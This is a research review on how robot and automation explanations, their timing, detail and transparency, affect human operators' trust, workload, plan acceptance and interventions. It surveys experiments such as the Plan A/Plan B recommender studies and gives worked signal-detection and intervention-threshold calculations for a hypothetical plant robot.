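If a long mission involves many corrections, an operator who reads them all at the start may forget some before they matter. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) split a model-reconciliation explanation into parts and give each part when the robot's next actions would otherwise puzzle the operator. Robot 3 could explain the blocked corridor at ten o'clock and explain later why it inspects Pump 14 before Pump 13.

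The parts of an explanation can depend on one another, so a later correction may make an earlier action look wrong. One version of the method therefore checks, after each new part, that everything the robot has done so far still makes sense. A less strict version explains only the next action, on the assumption that busy people don't look back at earlier ones. Another allows for several equally good plans and explains an action only if it fits none of the plans the operator might expect.

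Zakershahrak and colleagues tested these versions online with a simulated Mars rover. Participants supervised it through 30 actions and marked any that seemed questionable. The researchers had inserted two random actions among the 30. The introduction had left out several facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate the camera. Participants also had to solve three spatial puzzles as a side task.

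| When participants received the explanation | Accuracy in judging actions | Actions marked as questionable |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| In parts, at random points | 75% | 8.8 |
| In parts, when needed (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

Only two actions were really questionable, so most of the marks were false alarms. Explanations split into well-timed parts led to fewer false alarms (p < 0.001) and lower overall workload ratings. Splitting an explanation at random made people less accurate than giving it all at once, so the benefit came from matching each part to the action it explained. The three well-timed versions did not differ significantly from one another.

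These results don't show whether people became better at catching wrong actions. The researchers recruited 150 people, 30 per group, but kept only 94 because they excluded those who failed to identify the inserted actions. Each group lost 10 to 12 people, so there is no sign that any kind of explanation made such failures much more or less common.

An explanation timed to the action can also come too late. If Robot 3 explains its route through the loading bay only at the door, the operator has little time to remember the hosing. The re-plan prompt should include any facts that could change the operator's decision about the whole plan. Facts that only help the operator understand a later action can wait until that action.

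### Explaining a failure before or after it happens

An explanation can help in one way and harm in another. In the driving study, the level of explanation that people trusted most also gave them a higher workload than the simplest level. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) therefore compare types of explanation by their effects on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, published online in June. They use a spaceflight simulator where the situation keeps changing, while most other experiments on content and timing have used simpler tasks.

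*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) studied three kinds of failure explanation. The researchers filmed a Fetch robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray while an experimenter caused problems, such as moving the screw bin. In the baseline, the robot announced only that it could not complete its task. The reactive system waited for an action to fail and then named that action, for instance by saying that the robot could not pick up the screw because it could not detect it. The proactive system kept checking the assumptions behind the task and, when one no longer held, named it and the step that would fail as a result.

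Each of the 186 participants watched three videos online, one for each kind of explanation and each kind of failure. They then chose the cause of the failure from a list. These are the shares who chose correctly:

| Failure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

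Participants also trusted the proactive system most. Its average trust rating was 4.47 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.08 for the reactive system and 3.66 for the baseline. When asked which explanation they preferred, 127 participants chose the proactive one, 49 the reactive one and 7 the baseline.

The proactive explanation came earlier and gave a better reason, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of timing and content. Content probably accounts for much of the improvement in identifying causes, because the reactive explanation often named a symptom instead of the cause. When the bin was empty, for example, 52% of participants in the reactive condition thought the robot had failed to detect screws that were there. Ratings of timing also seem to depend on content. Participants rated the reactive system's timing as more appropriate than the baseline's (4.35 against 3.76 out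 of 7), even though both systems spoke at the same point.

Checking assumptions would suit Robot 3 well. If its planner had to list "loading bay clear of work crews" as an assumption, the screen could show it before the robot set off, and the operator could reject it. The designers would still have to choose the assumptions in advance, as LeMasurier and colleagues did by hand.

### Short or detailed, at once or in stages

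Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, come closer to separating content from timing. Sixty engineering students remotely operated a robot that visited three simulated patients. On the way to each patient, the robot met an obstacle, stopped and told the student how to steer round it. Half the students had 70 seconds for each obstacle, and the others had no limit. Every student received three kinds of instructions, one at each obstacle:

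- The high level gave eight separate instructions, such as "Turn left 90 degrees", each after the student had completed the one before.
- The medium level combined them into four shorter instructions, also given one after another.
- The low level gave all the turns in a single sentence before the student started.

The high and medium levels differ mainly in detail, and the medium and low levels mainly in timing. Timing mattered more. With or without a time limit, students did worse on every measure at the low level than at the others. They took longer, had more collisions, made more wrong movements and needed more help from the experimenter. They also gave lower ratings for trust, for how smoothly they worked with the robot and for how adequate the instructions were.

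Extra detail helped only when there was no time limit. Students then had fewer collisions (p = 0.025), made fewer wrong movements (p = 0.003) and asked for less help (p = 0.044) at the high level of detail than at the medium level. Completion times did not differ significantly. Under the time limit, the two levels did not differ significantly on any measure. The study found no sign that shorter instructions worked better under time pressure, although the researchers had expected this. With 30 students in each group, the study could have missed a small difference in either direction.

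The low level also left out when to move forward and when to stop, so timing may not be the only reason it did badly. All three levels gave steering instructions without reasons for the route. An operator following directions needs each one when it is time to act on it, but one deciding whether to approve Robot 3's detour needs the reasons before the robot leaves.

The useful amount of detail may also depend on how uncertain the situation is. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, participants diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from an AI system. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but more advanced explanations helped them particularly in those cases. The National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adds that explanations may directly affect decisions when people have enough time to review them. Robot 3's operator took 30 seconds to understand and answer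 the prompt. An operator could read one line with the route, the reason and the time of entering the loading bay in that time, and a button could show more detail for cases where the planner is unsure.

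## Whether explanations improve the choice of plan

A useful explanation of Robot 3's new route should help the operator accept the route when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers usually test this by asking participants to choose between two finished plans within a time limit. Software recommends one vehicle for a mission as Plan A and offers another as Plan B, and its recommendation is sometimes wrong. The researchers vary how much of the software's reasoning appears on the screen and count the right choices.

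### A mission with two plans

A group at the University of Western Australia has used one version of this task in a series of experiments, including the one in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). A map shows a search area and two uncrewed vehicles. Each vehicle has separate scores for how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it will burn. Lower scores are better, and percentages on the screen show how much each score counts in that mission. Hazards such as rain, shown as symbols on a vehicle's path, raise or lower its scores. A program called the Recommender takes all this into account and names Plan A.

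Suppose arrival time counts for 80% of a mission. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and Vehicle 2 needs 24, but a storm on Vehicle 1's path adds 10 minutes, so Vehicle 2 is the better choice on time. If the Recommender leaves out the storm, it will recommend Vehicle 1.

With low transparency, the participant sees the recommendation and how heavily the Recommender weighted each score. With high transparency, the participant also sees bar graphs of the scores, the hazards the Recommender included and the amount it added or subtracted for each. The bar for Vehicle 1 would show 20 minutes and no storm symbol, so a participant who compared the graph with the map could catch the mistake. In some missions the Recommender's mistake is too small to change which vehicle is better, which discourages participants from rejecting Plan A whenever they spot an error.

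The task is much simpler than re-planning at the plant. Participants cannot edit a plan, and because one of the two vehicles is always right, rejecting a wrong plan always leads to the right one. At the plant, an operator who rejects the loading bay still has to find another route for Robot 3.

### Separating good judgement from agreement

A participant can raise their hit rate simply by agreeing more often. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates a person's ability to tell right plans from wrong ones from their general readiness to agree. Let H be the hit rate, and F the share of wrong plans that the person accepts, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are then

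- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal, bell-shaped distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.25) is −0.67.

We can picture each plan as giving the operator an impression of how good it is. Right plans look better on average than wrong ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. A d′ of 0 means the operator cannot tell right plans from wrong ones. The operator accepts every plan that looks better than some cut-off, and c is how far that cut-off lies above the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting plans.

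In the earlier example of 100 prompts at the plant, adding a fluent explanation changes these measures as follows:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.28 + 0.67 = 1.96 | −0.30 |
| Fluent explanation | 0.975 | 0.75 | 1.96 − 0.67 = 1.29 | −1.32 |

(The sums use unrounded values of z.) The hit rate went up, but the operator became worse at telling right plans from wrong ones and much more willing to agree. If only hit rates had been reported, this explanation would have looked like a success.

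### The US Army experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from researchers connected with the US Army Research Laboratory. In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent gave them a first and a second recommendation for every mission. All participants worked at each of the three SAT levels, the highest of which also showed uncertainty.

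The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level of transparency. In those missions it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, much as Robot 3's planner has no record of the crew with the hoses. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not increase.

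Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with 53 students, using a simulation called IMPACT in which an agent helps defend a military base with several kinds of vehicle. Plan A was right in five of every eight missions, so a student who always agreed with the agent would have been right 62.5% of the time. Accuracy rose with the SAT level, but the students' workload ratings did not.

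The two experiments had different usability results when the system showed its uncertainty. According to a report by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DST Group), participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment found the system more usable when it gave its reasoning and uncertainty. In a 2016 paper by Stowers and colleagues, adding information about uncertainty lowered the usability ratings. People may dislike information that helps them, so usability ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation improves decisions.

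A smaller IMPACT study comes closest to real re-planning. In Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues' *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), participants chose a plan, then received an update that could change which plan was best. The agent either criticised or praised their first choice. Participants trusted the agent more and had a higher opinion of it when it was critical, whatever the level of transparency. The effect seemed strongest when transparency was low, perhaps because the comment was then one of the few clues to the agent's judgement.

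Greater trust in an agent that criticises the operator does not necessarily lead to better plans. Justified criticism may prompt the operator to drop a plan that the update has made obsolete. But Robot 3's planner could also criticise an operator for avoiding the loading bay, and an operator who trusted it more might then give up a sound objection.

### More right plans accepted, as many wrong ones

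The Western Australian experiments use many more missions per person, so they can measure acceptance of right and wrong plans separately with more precision. In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students complete 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and participants had up to 25 seconds per mission. These are the averages for the 64 students who saw no information about the Recommender's confidence:

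| Transparency | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.79 | −0.23 | 81.8% |
| High | 0.91 | 0.73 | 2.18 | −0.40 | 86.5% |

The last column can be calculated from the two rates and the 75% reliability. The d′ values are slightly higher than the average rates would give, because the researchers calculated d′ for each person before averaging. Participants also made correct decisions about a second faster with high transparency.

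Participants' sensitivity improved, but only because they accepted more of the right plans. Their hit rate rose from 0.85 to 0.91, while their correct rejection rate stayed level. If they had only become readier to agree, without getting better at telling right plans from wrong ones, the same rise in the hit rate would have lowered the correct rejection rate to about 0.61.

The same students chose the right vehicle in 84% of 20 practice missions without any advice. With the Recommender's help, they did about as well with low transparency as they had alone, and slightly better with high transparency. The comparison is rough because the practice missions were few and came first.

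### Telling people how confident the planner is

Transparency about reasons might work better if the planner also indicated when to look closely. The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each plan. They learned beforehand that these words meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate.

Information about the Recommender's confidence made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, and it did not change the effect of transparency. But the students did use it. When the Recommender was highly confident, they accepted 91% of right plans and rejected 64% of wrong ones. When it was only somewhat confident, they accepted 87% and rejected 74%. They accepted plans more readily when confidence was high, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell right plans from wrong ones, did not differ significantly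 between the two kinds of mission.

This gained so little partly because the design made even "somewhat" confident advice right more often than not, so rejecting a plan because of the label alone would usually have been a mistake. The label could help only by getting people to check the graphs against the map more carefully when confidence was low. If they had done so, high transparency should have helped most in those missions, but the researchers found no sign that it did.

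McGuirl and Sarter found a similar pattern among pilots, in a study summarised by Tatasciore and colleagues. A system advised the pilots about ice on the aircraft. Those who saw its confidence updated as conditions changed were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them disagreed with the system whenever its confidence was low, even when it was right.

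### When the planner is less reliable

The benefit of an explanation may depend on how often the planner is right. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 participants a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. They counted a mission as reliable only if both the plan and the information behind it were correct, so the plans themselves were right somewhat more often than that. Each person completed 120 missions at one level of reliability and one level of transparency. Participants at the lower level of transparency saw the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, and those at the higher level also saw how it had calculated them.

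Participants also had to judge whether the information was accurate. A hit required both accepting the right plan and judging its information correctly. This was a stricter test than in the other experiments, because someone who agreed blindly would fail whenever the plan was right but its information was inaccurate.

When people saw the calculations, hit rates were about equally high at both levels of reliability, but without the calculations, hit rates were lower when the Recommender was less reliable. An unreliable planner seems to make people suspicious of its good plans too, and seeing the calculation lets them confirm that a particular plan is sound.

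Transparency gave no such protection against misuse. Participants who saw the calculations rejected 76% of the less reliable Recommender's wrong plans but 65% of the more reliable one's. Those who saw only the final scores rejected 67% of the more reliable Recommender's wrong plans. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants looked less carefully at the explanations when the Recommender was nearly always right. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for transparency's benefit, because the interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant for correct rejections (p = 0.12). Each participant also saw at most 12 wrong plans at 90% reliability, too few to measure one person's rate precisely.

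This implies that the plant will need another safeguard if the planner improves. As Robot 3's routes get better, the operator will have less reason to read the explanations and will be more likely to miss the occasional bad route.

### Information without a recommendation

One possible remedy is to leave out the recommendation and show only the information, so that the operator has to think about it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). They had 142 students complete 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, another saw the calculated scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the system had worked them out. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

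Recommendations raised accuracy from 0.85 to 0.89. On missions with a recommendation, students who had extra information were more accurate (0.91) than those who had none (p = 0.01). Extra information made no significant difference on missions without a recommendation. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had to decide for themselves.

This pattern is less certain than it looks. The effect was significant in one condition and not in the other, but that does not establish that the two effects differ, and a direct test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.28). Also, only the students with extra information had to judge its accuracy after every mission, which may have encouraged them to check.

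Students examined the information slightly more closely when they had no recommendation. They correctly judged the information's accuracy in 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and it did not lead to better choices. On this evidence, the designers at the plant have little reason to hide the planner's preferred route to make the operator think harder.

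### Six experiments together

Individual experiments in this series have not always produced consistent results. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in which the Recommender was right 80% of the time. The experiments mainly tested whether people do better when they choose the level of transparency themselves, and participants did not. High transparency raised the hit rate in both experiments, but the overall tests found no significant effect on sensitivity.

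The researchers therefore combined the two experiments with four earlier ones from the same laboratory, giving more weight to those with more precise results. On average, high transparency led to

- better sensitivity and a higher hit rate
- faster correct decisions, lower workload and greater trust
- no significant change in the correct rejection rate
- a stronger bias towards agreeing with the Recommender.

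This is the best single estimate for the Plan A/Plan B task, but it covers one laboratory, one task and mostly young students. It also seems to leave out an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues with a similar task, which, according to the 2024 paper, found that more transparency lowered both correct rejections and sensitivity. All four earlier experiments in the combined analysis found better sensitivity, so this one cannot be among them. It may have been excluded because the displays it compared were too different.

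The practical value of these effects depends on how often the planner is right. In the first of the 2025 experiments, the hit rate rose from 0.88 to 0.92. With advice right 80% of the time, that adds 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 percentage points of correct decisions. Wrong plans make up only 20% of the total, so the correct rejection rate would have to fall by 16 points to cancel this gain. More generally, with p as the share of plans that are right,

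- fall in correct rejection rate that cancels the gain = rise in hit rate × p / (1 − p)

| Share of plans that are right | Fall that cancels a 4-point rise in hit rate |
|---|---|
| 62.5% | 6.7 points |
| 75% | 12 points |
| 80% | 16 points |
| 90% | 36 points |

The correct rejection rate fell slightly in that experiment, but not significantly. Judging from the average hit rates and values of c, the drop was roughly 5 points, which would offset about 1 of the 3.2 points gained and still leave the students with a net gain.

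The table also shows that overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of explanations. With a planner that is right 90% of the time, an explanation could make the operator miss a third more of the bad plans and still appear to improve decisions. This matters when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If Robot 3 drives into the hoses, repairs may take days, while needlessly sending it the long way round takes a few extra minutes. Suppose accepting a wrong plan does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With a planner that is right 80% of the time, a fall of 4 points in the correct rejection rate would cancel the benefit, compared with 16 points if both errors were equally harmful. At forty times the harm, a fall of less than half a point would cancel it, which is far too small for any of these experiments to detect.

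### Experiments in which people rejected more wrong plans

Other researchers have found that transparency also helps people catch mistakes. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, systematically searched for experiments in safety-critical fields published up to the start of January 2021 and found 17. In six of them, people responded to proposals from software. Four of the six reported how accurately people judged the proposals. In three, people with more transparency made better use of right proposals and rejected more wrong ones, while the fourth showed no effect. None of the six showed a change in workload.

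The review does not settle the matter, because it counts how many experiments found an effect without estimating its size. Its authors could not combine the numbers because some of the papers reported very few statistics. They appear to have included Bhaskara and colleagues' experiment and counted it as an improvement in accuracy. Whether that experiment shows an improvement may therefore depend on which levels of transparency or which measures one compares.

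A study of drone swarms gives a reason to expect that transparency improves rejections. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, had 32 people work with a simulated swarm that was either 70% or 90% reliable, with or without transparency. The researchers distinguished trust based on reliability, which people build by watching a system succeed, from trust based on transparency, which they build by seeing how it works. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, report that in this study trust based on transparency increased correct rejections, while trust based on reliability led to fewer rejections overall.

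A companion study, *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, examines the effect of reliability alone. The swarm recommended whether to collect possible targets. When its recommendations were more reliable, people accepted more of the correct ones but rejected fewer of the incorrect ones. An operator who trusts Robot 3 because its last fifty routes were fine has no particular reason to question the next one, while an operator who trusts it because its routes follow from its map may ask whether the map is up to date.

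### Why the findings differ

Reliability probably explains part of the disagreement about rejections. In the US Army experiments, the first recommendation was wrong in three of eight missions, so participants had good reason to check every plan. The Western Australian Recommender was usually right 75% to 90% of the time, and Gegoff and colleagues' participants rejected fewer wrong plans when it was more reliable. But reliability cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Hussein and colleagues found benefits from transparency with the swarm at both 70% and 90% reliability.

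The two systems also made different kinds of mistakes. Mercado and colleagues' agent erred because it lacked outside information, and participants could check its stated reasons against the commander's message. The Recommender made arithmetic errors, and to find one, a participant had to compare each bar in the graph with the symbols on the map. Robot 3 doesn't know about the hosing, so its case is more like the agent's, which is a hopeful sign for explanations at the plant. But because noticing missing information is a different task from checking sums, a designer should be cautious about applying the Western Australian numbers to Robot 3.

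The Recommender's display may have encouraged agreement. For each score, it outlined in green the bar of the vehicle that the Recommender rated better, even when the Recommender was wrong. A hurried participant could count the green outlines, which would usually support Plan A, without checking where the numbers came from. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not test the display without the outlines. The simple graphics seem to have saved time. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, students who saw the full calculations decided faster (15.7 seconds) than those who saw only the final scores (19.9 seconds). However, van de Merwe and colleagues list a vehicle-management experiment in which more transparency slowed people down.

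People may need practice before an explanation helps them. In the second of the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, students completed three blocks of 50 missions. High transparency made no difference to sensitivity in their first block, but in their last it improved sensitivity (p = 0.03), hit rates and decision times. The first experiment mixed missions with high and low transparency at random, which may have prevented students from settling into a way of using the graphs. It also gave them six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared, so the explanation may have had less to add.

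Results from students may also not apply to operators. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used people without expertise in the work they were simulating. Experts might be better at spotting a wrong plan without an explanation, which would leave less room for improvement, or they might get more from an explanation because they know what to look for. Participants in the Western Australian experiments also learned after each mission whether they and the Recommender had been right, but the plant's operator may never find out that a rejected route would have worked.

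These experiments differ from actual re-planning mainly because most of them consist of separate choices. Each mission starts afresh, nothing moves while the participant reads, and a mistake has no effect on the next mission. In an actual mission, the operator has to notice the prompt, recall what the robot was doing and decide while the other robots keep moving. In experiments that added time pressure or a second task, these reduced accuracy, and transparency did not eliminate the loss.

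Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, came much closer to such conditions by running three experiments with licensed crews in full nuclear power plant simulators, where the plant keeps running and one event leads to another. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing at the level of individual components, for example next to the relevant controller. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators responded faster, noticed more deviations and achieved more of their goals.

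In the third experiment, an automated agent ran whole procedures, and separate screens showed its past and current activities. The benefits disappeared, and operators detected fewer deviations and checked the plant's condition less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate screens drew attention away from the plant, and that operators lacked the capacity to monitor both the plant and the agent at once. The experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so it cannot show which change caused these effects. For Robot 3, the result is a reason to put the explanation on the map beside the route, where the operator can compare it with the other robots' positions, rather than in a separate window.

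## Whether explanations reduce unnecessary interventions

Suppose Robot 3 stops at a half-open door and the operator reroutes it. If the robot's planner was about to find a way through, the intervention was unnecessary, but the log records only the new route.

### How to tell whether an intervention was needed

In a simulator, researchers can return to the moment when the operator stepped in, let the robot continue alone and compare the two results. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, did this for a robot exploring tunnels and compared the areas it covered. Such a comparison includes only the outcome the researchers chose to measure, so it leaves out the time the operator took away from other work and any danger the robot happened to escape in the replay.

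Jiang and colleagues summarise a 2022 study in which Robinson and colleagues compared human-robot teams with fully autonomous teams in real search-and-rescue missions. The study found that operators' interventions sometimes helped, but at other times were unneeded or did harm. Nobody can replay a real mission with only the intervention changed, so the missions compared also differed in other ways.

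Researchers can also compare what the operator did with the best action they know of. For example, they can make the robot fail at a chosen point and count every earlier intervention as unnecessary. This is easy, but it relies on the experimenter being right about the best action. An operator who foresees the failure and prevents it will get a bad score, as will one who notices a problem the experimenter overlooked.

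Expert raters can consider what the operator knew at the time, and they can judge both real and simulated missions. But raters who know how a mission ended may let the result influence their judgement. Raters may also disagree about how much a needless intervention matters. For the dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), experts discussed how to measure human control over a firefighting robot. Two of them thought it hardly matters if people step in when the robot is doing fine, as long as they also step in when it isn't. This makes sense if control over one robot is the only concern, but at the plant a needless intervention can keep three other robots waiting.

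Whichever method researchers use, a simple count of interventions is not enough. Norton, Admoni and colleagues, in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*, list interventions among the events that can help a robot assess its own proficiency. A low count may mean that the robot is good, but it may also mean that the operator isn't watching. Verhagen therefore distinguishes two rates:

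- hit rate = needed interventions / all situations that needed one
- true discovery rate = needed interventions / all interventions

(For re-plan prompts, this hit rate corresponds to the correct rejection rate, because the needed interventions are rejections of wrong plans.)

The earlier example of 100 re-plan prompts shows why researchers need both rates. The fluent explanation raises the true discovery rate from 65% (15 of 23 interventions) to 71% (5 of 7), even though the operator catches only 5 wrong plans instead of 15.

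### When it is worth stepping in

Operators have to decide before they know whether the robot needs help. Let q be the chance that the robot is failing, B the amount a needed override saves, and C the amount a needless override costs. (C stood for the correct rejection rate in earlier formulas.) On average, an override is worthwhile if qB is greater than (1 − q)C, which is the same as

- q > C / (B + C)

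Suppose an override at the half-open door takes 20 seconds. If Robot 3 is stuck, the override saves a net 180 seconds of robot time. If the robot would have got through by itself, the override wastes 20 seconds. Overriding therefore saves time on average when the chance that the robot is stuck is above 20/200, or 10%, so an operator who sees a 20% chance should step in. Four out of five overrides made at that 20% chance will be unnecessary, but all five together save an average of 20 seconds each, so an unnecessary intervention can still be a good decision.

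The threshold rises when other robots are waiting for the operator. Each of them loses 20 seconds during the override, whether or not Robot 3 needed it. For every waiting robot, C goes up by 20 seconds and B goes down by 20:

| Other robots waiting | B | C | Step in if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 seconds | 20 seconds | 10% |
| 1 | 160 seconds | 40 seconds | 20% |
| 2 | 140 seconds | 60 seconds | 30% |
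| 3 | 120 seconds | 80 seconds | 40% |

With two robots waiting, the operator who sees a 20% chance of failure should leave Robot 3 alone, because an override would now lose 20 seconds on average. A busy operator should therefore require a higher chance of failure before overriding.

If a failure would do serious damage, intervening can be worthwhile even when the failure is unlikely. Suppose Robot 3 may be about to drive into the hoses, and stopping it in time would save an hour of robot time. Even with three robots waiting, intervening is worthwhile if the chance of that failure is above about 2%.

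### Better estimates or less vigilance

An explanation can reduce unnecessary interventions by correcting the operator's estimate of q. If the screen shows "waiting for automatic door to open", the operator has reason to think Robot 3 will soon move. A message such as "door not on map, no route found" gives the operator reason to step in.

An explanation can also make the operator less vigilant without improving the estimate. A screen full of sensible reasons may give the impression that everything is under control, so the operator looks at the robot less often. This would also reduce unnecessary interventions, along with the needed ones. Suppose Robot 3 stops 100 times and is really stuck 20 times:

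| | Interventions when stuck (20 stops) | Interventions when not stuck (80 stops) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Explanation that corrects the estimate | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Explanation that lowers vigilance | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The explanation that lowers vigilance produces the fewest interventions, but the operator misses 12 of the 20 failures. An experiment can distinguish a drop in unnecessary interventions from a drop in vigilance only if the robot sometimes fails and the researchers count the failures that people miss.

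### A toy robot and a game of Snake

*Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) tested whether people are more willing to leave a robot alone if they know what to expect from it. Sixty people aged 19 to 61 each watched a small robot called Cozmo drive across three large picture maps, for about a minute per map. They had to press a button whenever it entered a certain type of square, such as a comet square on the space map.

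At the same time, participants played Snake, a computer game in which they steered a growing snake towards food without hitting the walls or its own body. They could not pause the game, so looking at the robot was likely to hurt their play. The researchers used game performance to estimate how willing people were to neglect the robot.

All participants heard which squares to watch for, and half also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid them. Each participant saw one run without an error, one with an early error and one with a late error, in varying order. The robot, Cozmo, wore a different colour of tape in each run, and the researchers told participants that they were seeing three different robots.

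Over the whole experiment, the explanation had no significant effect on game performance. Its effect differed between maps for both key presses (p = 0.045) and the number of times the snake died (p = 0.014). On the first two maps, participants with the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often. By the third, the two groups performed about equally well. None of the differences on individual maps was significant, so the evidence for an early benefit is modest.

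Rosenthal and Carter suggest that the explanation helped while the robot was new, and that people later learned what to expect by watching. But everyone saw the maps in the same order, so something about the third map could also account for the change.

The explanation had no overall effect on trust ratings, even on the maps where it seemed to affect behaviour. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that questionnaires miss subtle changes in trust. The questionnaire did detect larger changes, since participants rated the robot as less trustworthy and less reliable after an error. Alternatively, the explanation may have changed how people divided their attention without changing how much they trusted the robot.

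The experiment gives no clear sign that the explanation made people miss errors, since both groups reported them quickly and accurately. But the task may have been too easy to show a difference, because participants watched only one robot, on a table beside them, and it made at most one error per run. The explanation was also unreliable. The robot entered the squares it was supposed to avoid in two of its three runs, so more attention to the game did not necessarily reflect a better estimate.

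Participants also could not intervene, because the button only made the computer beep while the robot drove on. The study therefore measures willingness to leave a robot alone, which should be related to unnecessary interventions but is not a count of them.

### When novices and experts step in

Jiang and colleagues let people redirect the robot only once per mission. They recruited 27 participants from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. Eleven were novices, eleven had some experience with AI or robotics but not with this simulator and mission, and five were experienced.

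Each participant supervised a simulated tracked robot in four tunnel systems. The robot had to explore as much as possible in a limited time, but it could get stuck on slopes or in narrow passages, or waste time in tunnels it had already visited. Participants could help by placing a waypoint on the map, which ended the simulation for them. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much area the robot covered. Everyone saw the same recording up to the point where they stepped in.

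Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants. They often reacted to visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall. The other two groups gave the robot more time to recover and intervened closer to the failures the researchers had planned.

Most people placed the waypoint near the robot, but a waypoint also sets the direction the robot should face. Experts pointed the robot away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often chose a poor direction, which led to detours, and in one scenario they sent the robot into a narrow tunnel without recognising the problem.

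Robots that received help from expert or intermediate participants covered significantly more area than robots working alone. Help from novices made no significant difference (p = 0.13), and some of it reduced the area covered. Novices nevertheless rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for intermediates. Only 19 participants gave these ratings.

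In the third scenario, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake until near the end, when it entered a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. One expert said that in another scenario, the robot would probably have returned to the efficient route if they had waited longer.

The threshold rule helps explain why waiting can be sensible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a stopped robot is stuck, and a robot that isn't stuck has a 75% chance of moving again within 10 seconds. If it still hasn't moved by then, the chance that it is stuck rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50%. Waiting delays an intervention by at most 10 seconds and avoids most of the unnecessary ones. Experts may know from experience how long a robot usually needs to recover, and an explanation could give novices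 the same information.

The study did not vary explanations, so it did not test whether they reduce unnecessary interventions. Its statistics also deserve some caution. The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated each person's four interventions as if they came from different people, which makes differences look more certain than they are, and that the comparison used only one run of the robot alone in each scenario. The results for experts are particularly uncertain because there were only five of them.

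After the experiment, most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, and this preference was strongest among novices. Such requests could reduce unnecessary interventions if the robot can detect when it is failing. But the robot in the third scenario was not stuck and might not have detected its mistake.

### Supervising a firefighting robot

Verhagen, at Delft University of Technology, ran an experiment that varied explanations and recorded interventions. Seventy-two participants each completed two simulated missions of up to 15 minutes. A robot searched a burning building with 14 offices, and decisions came up, such as whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first.

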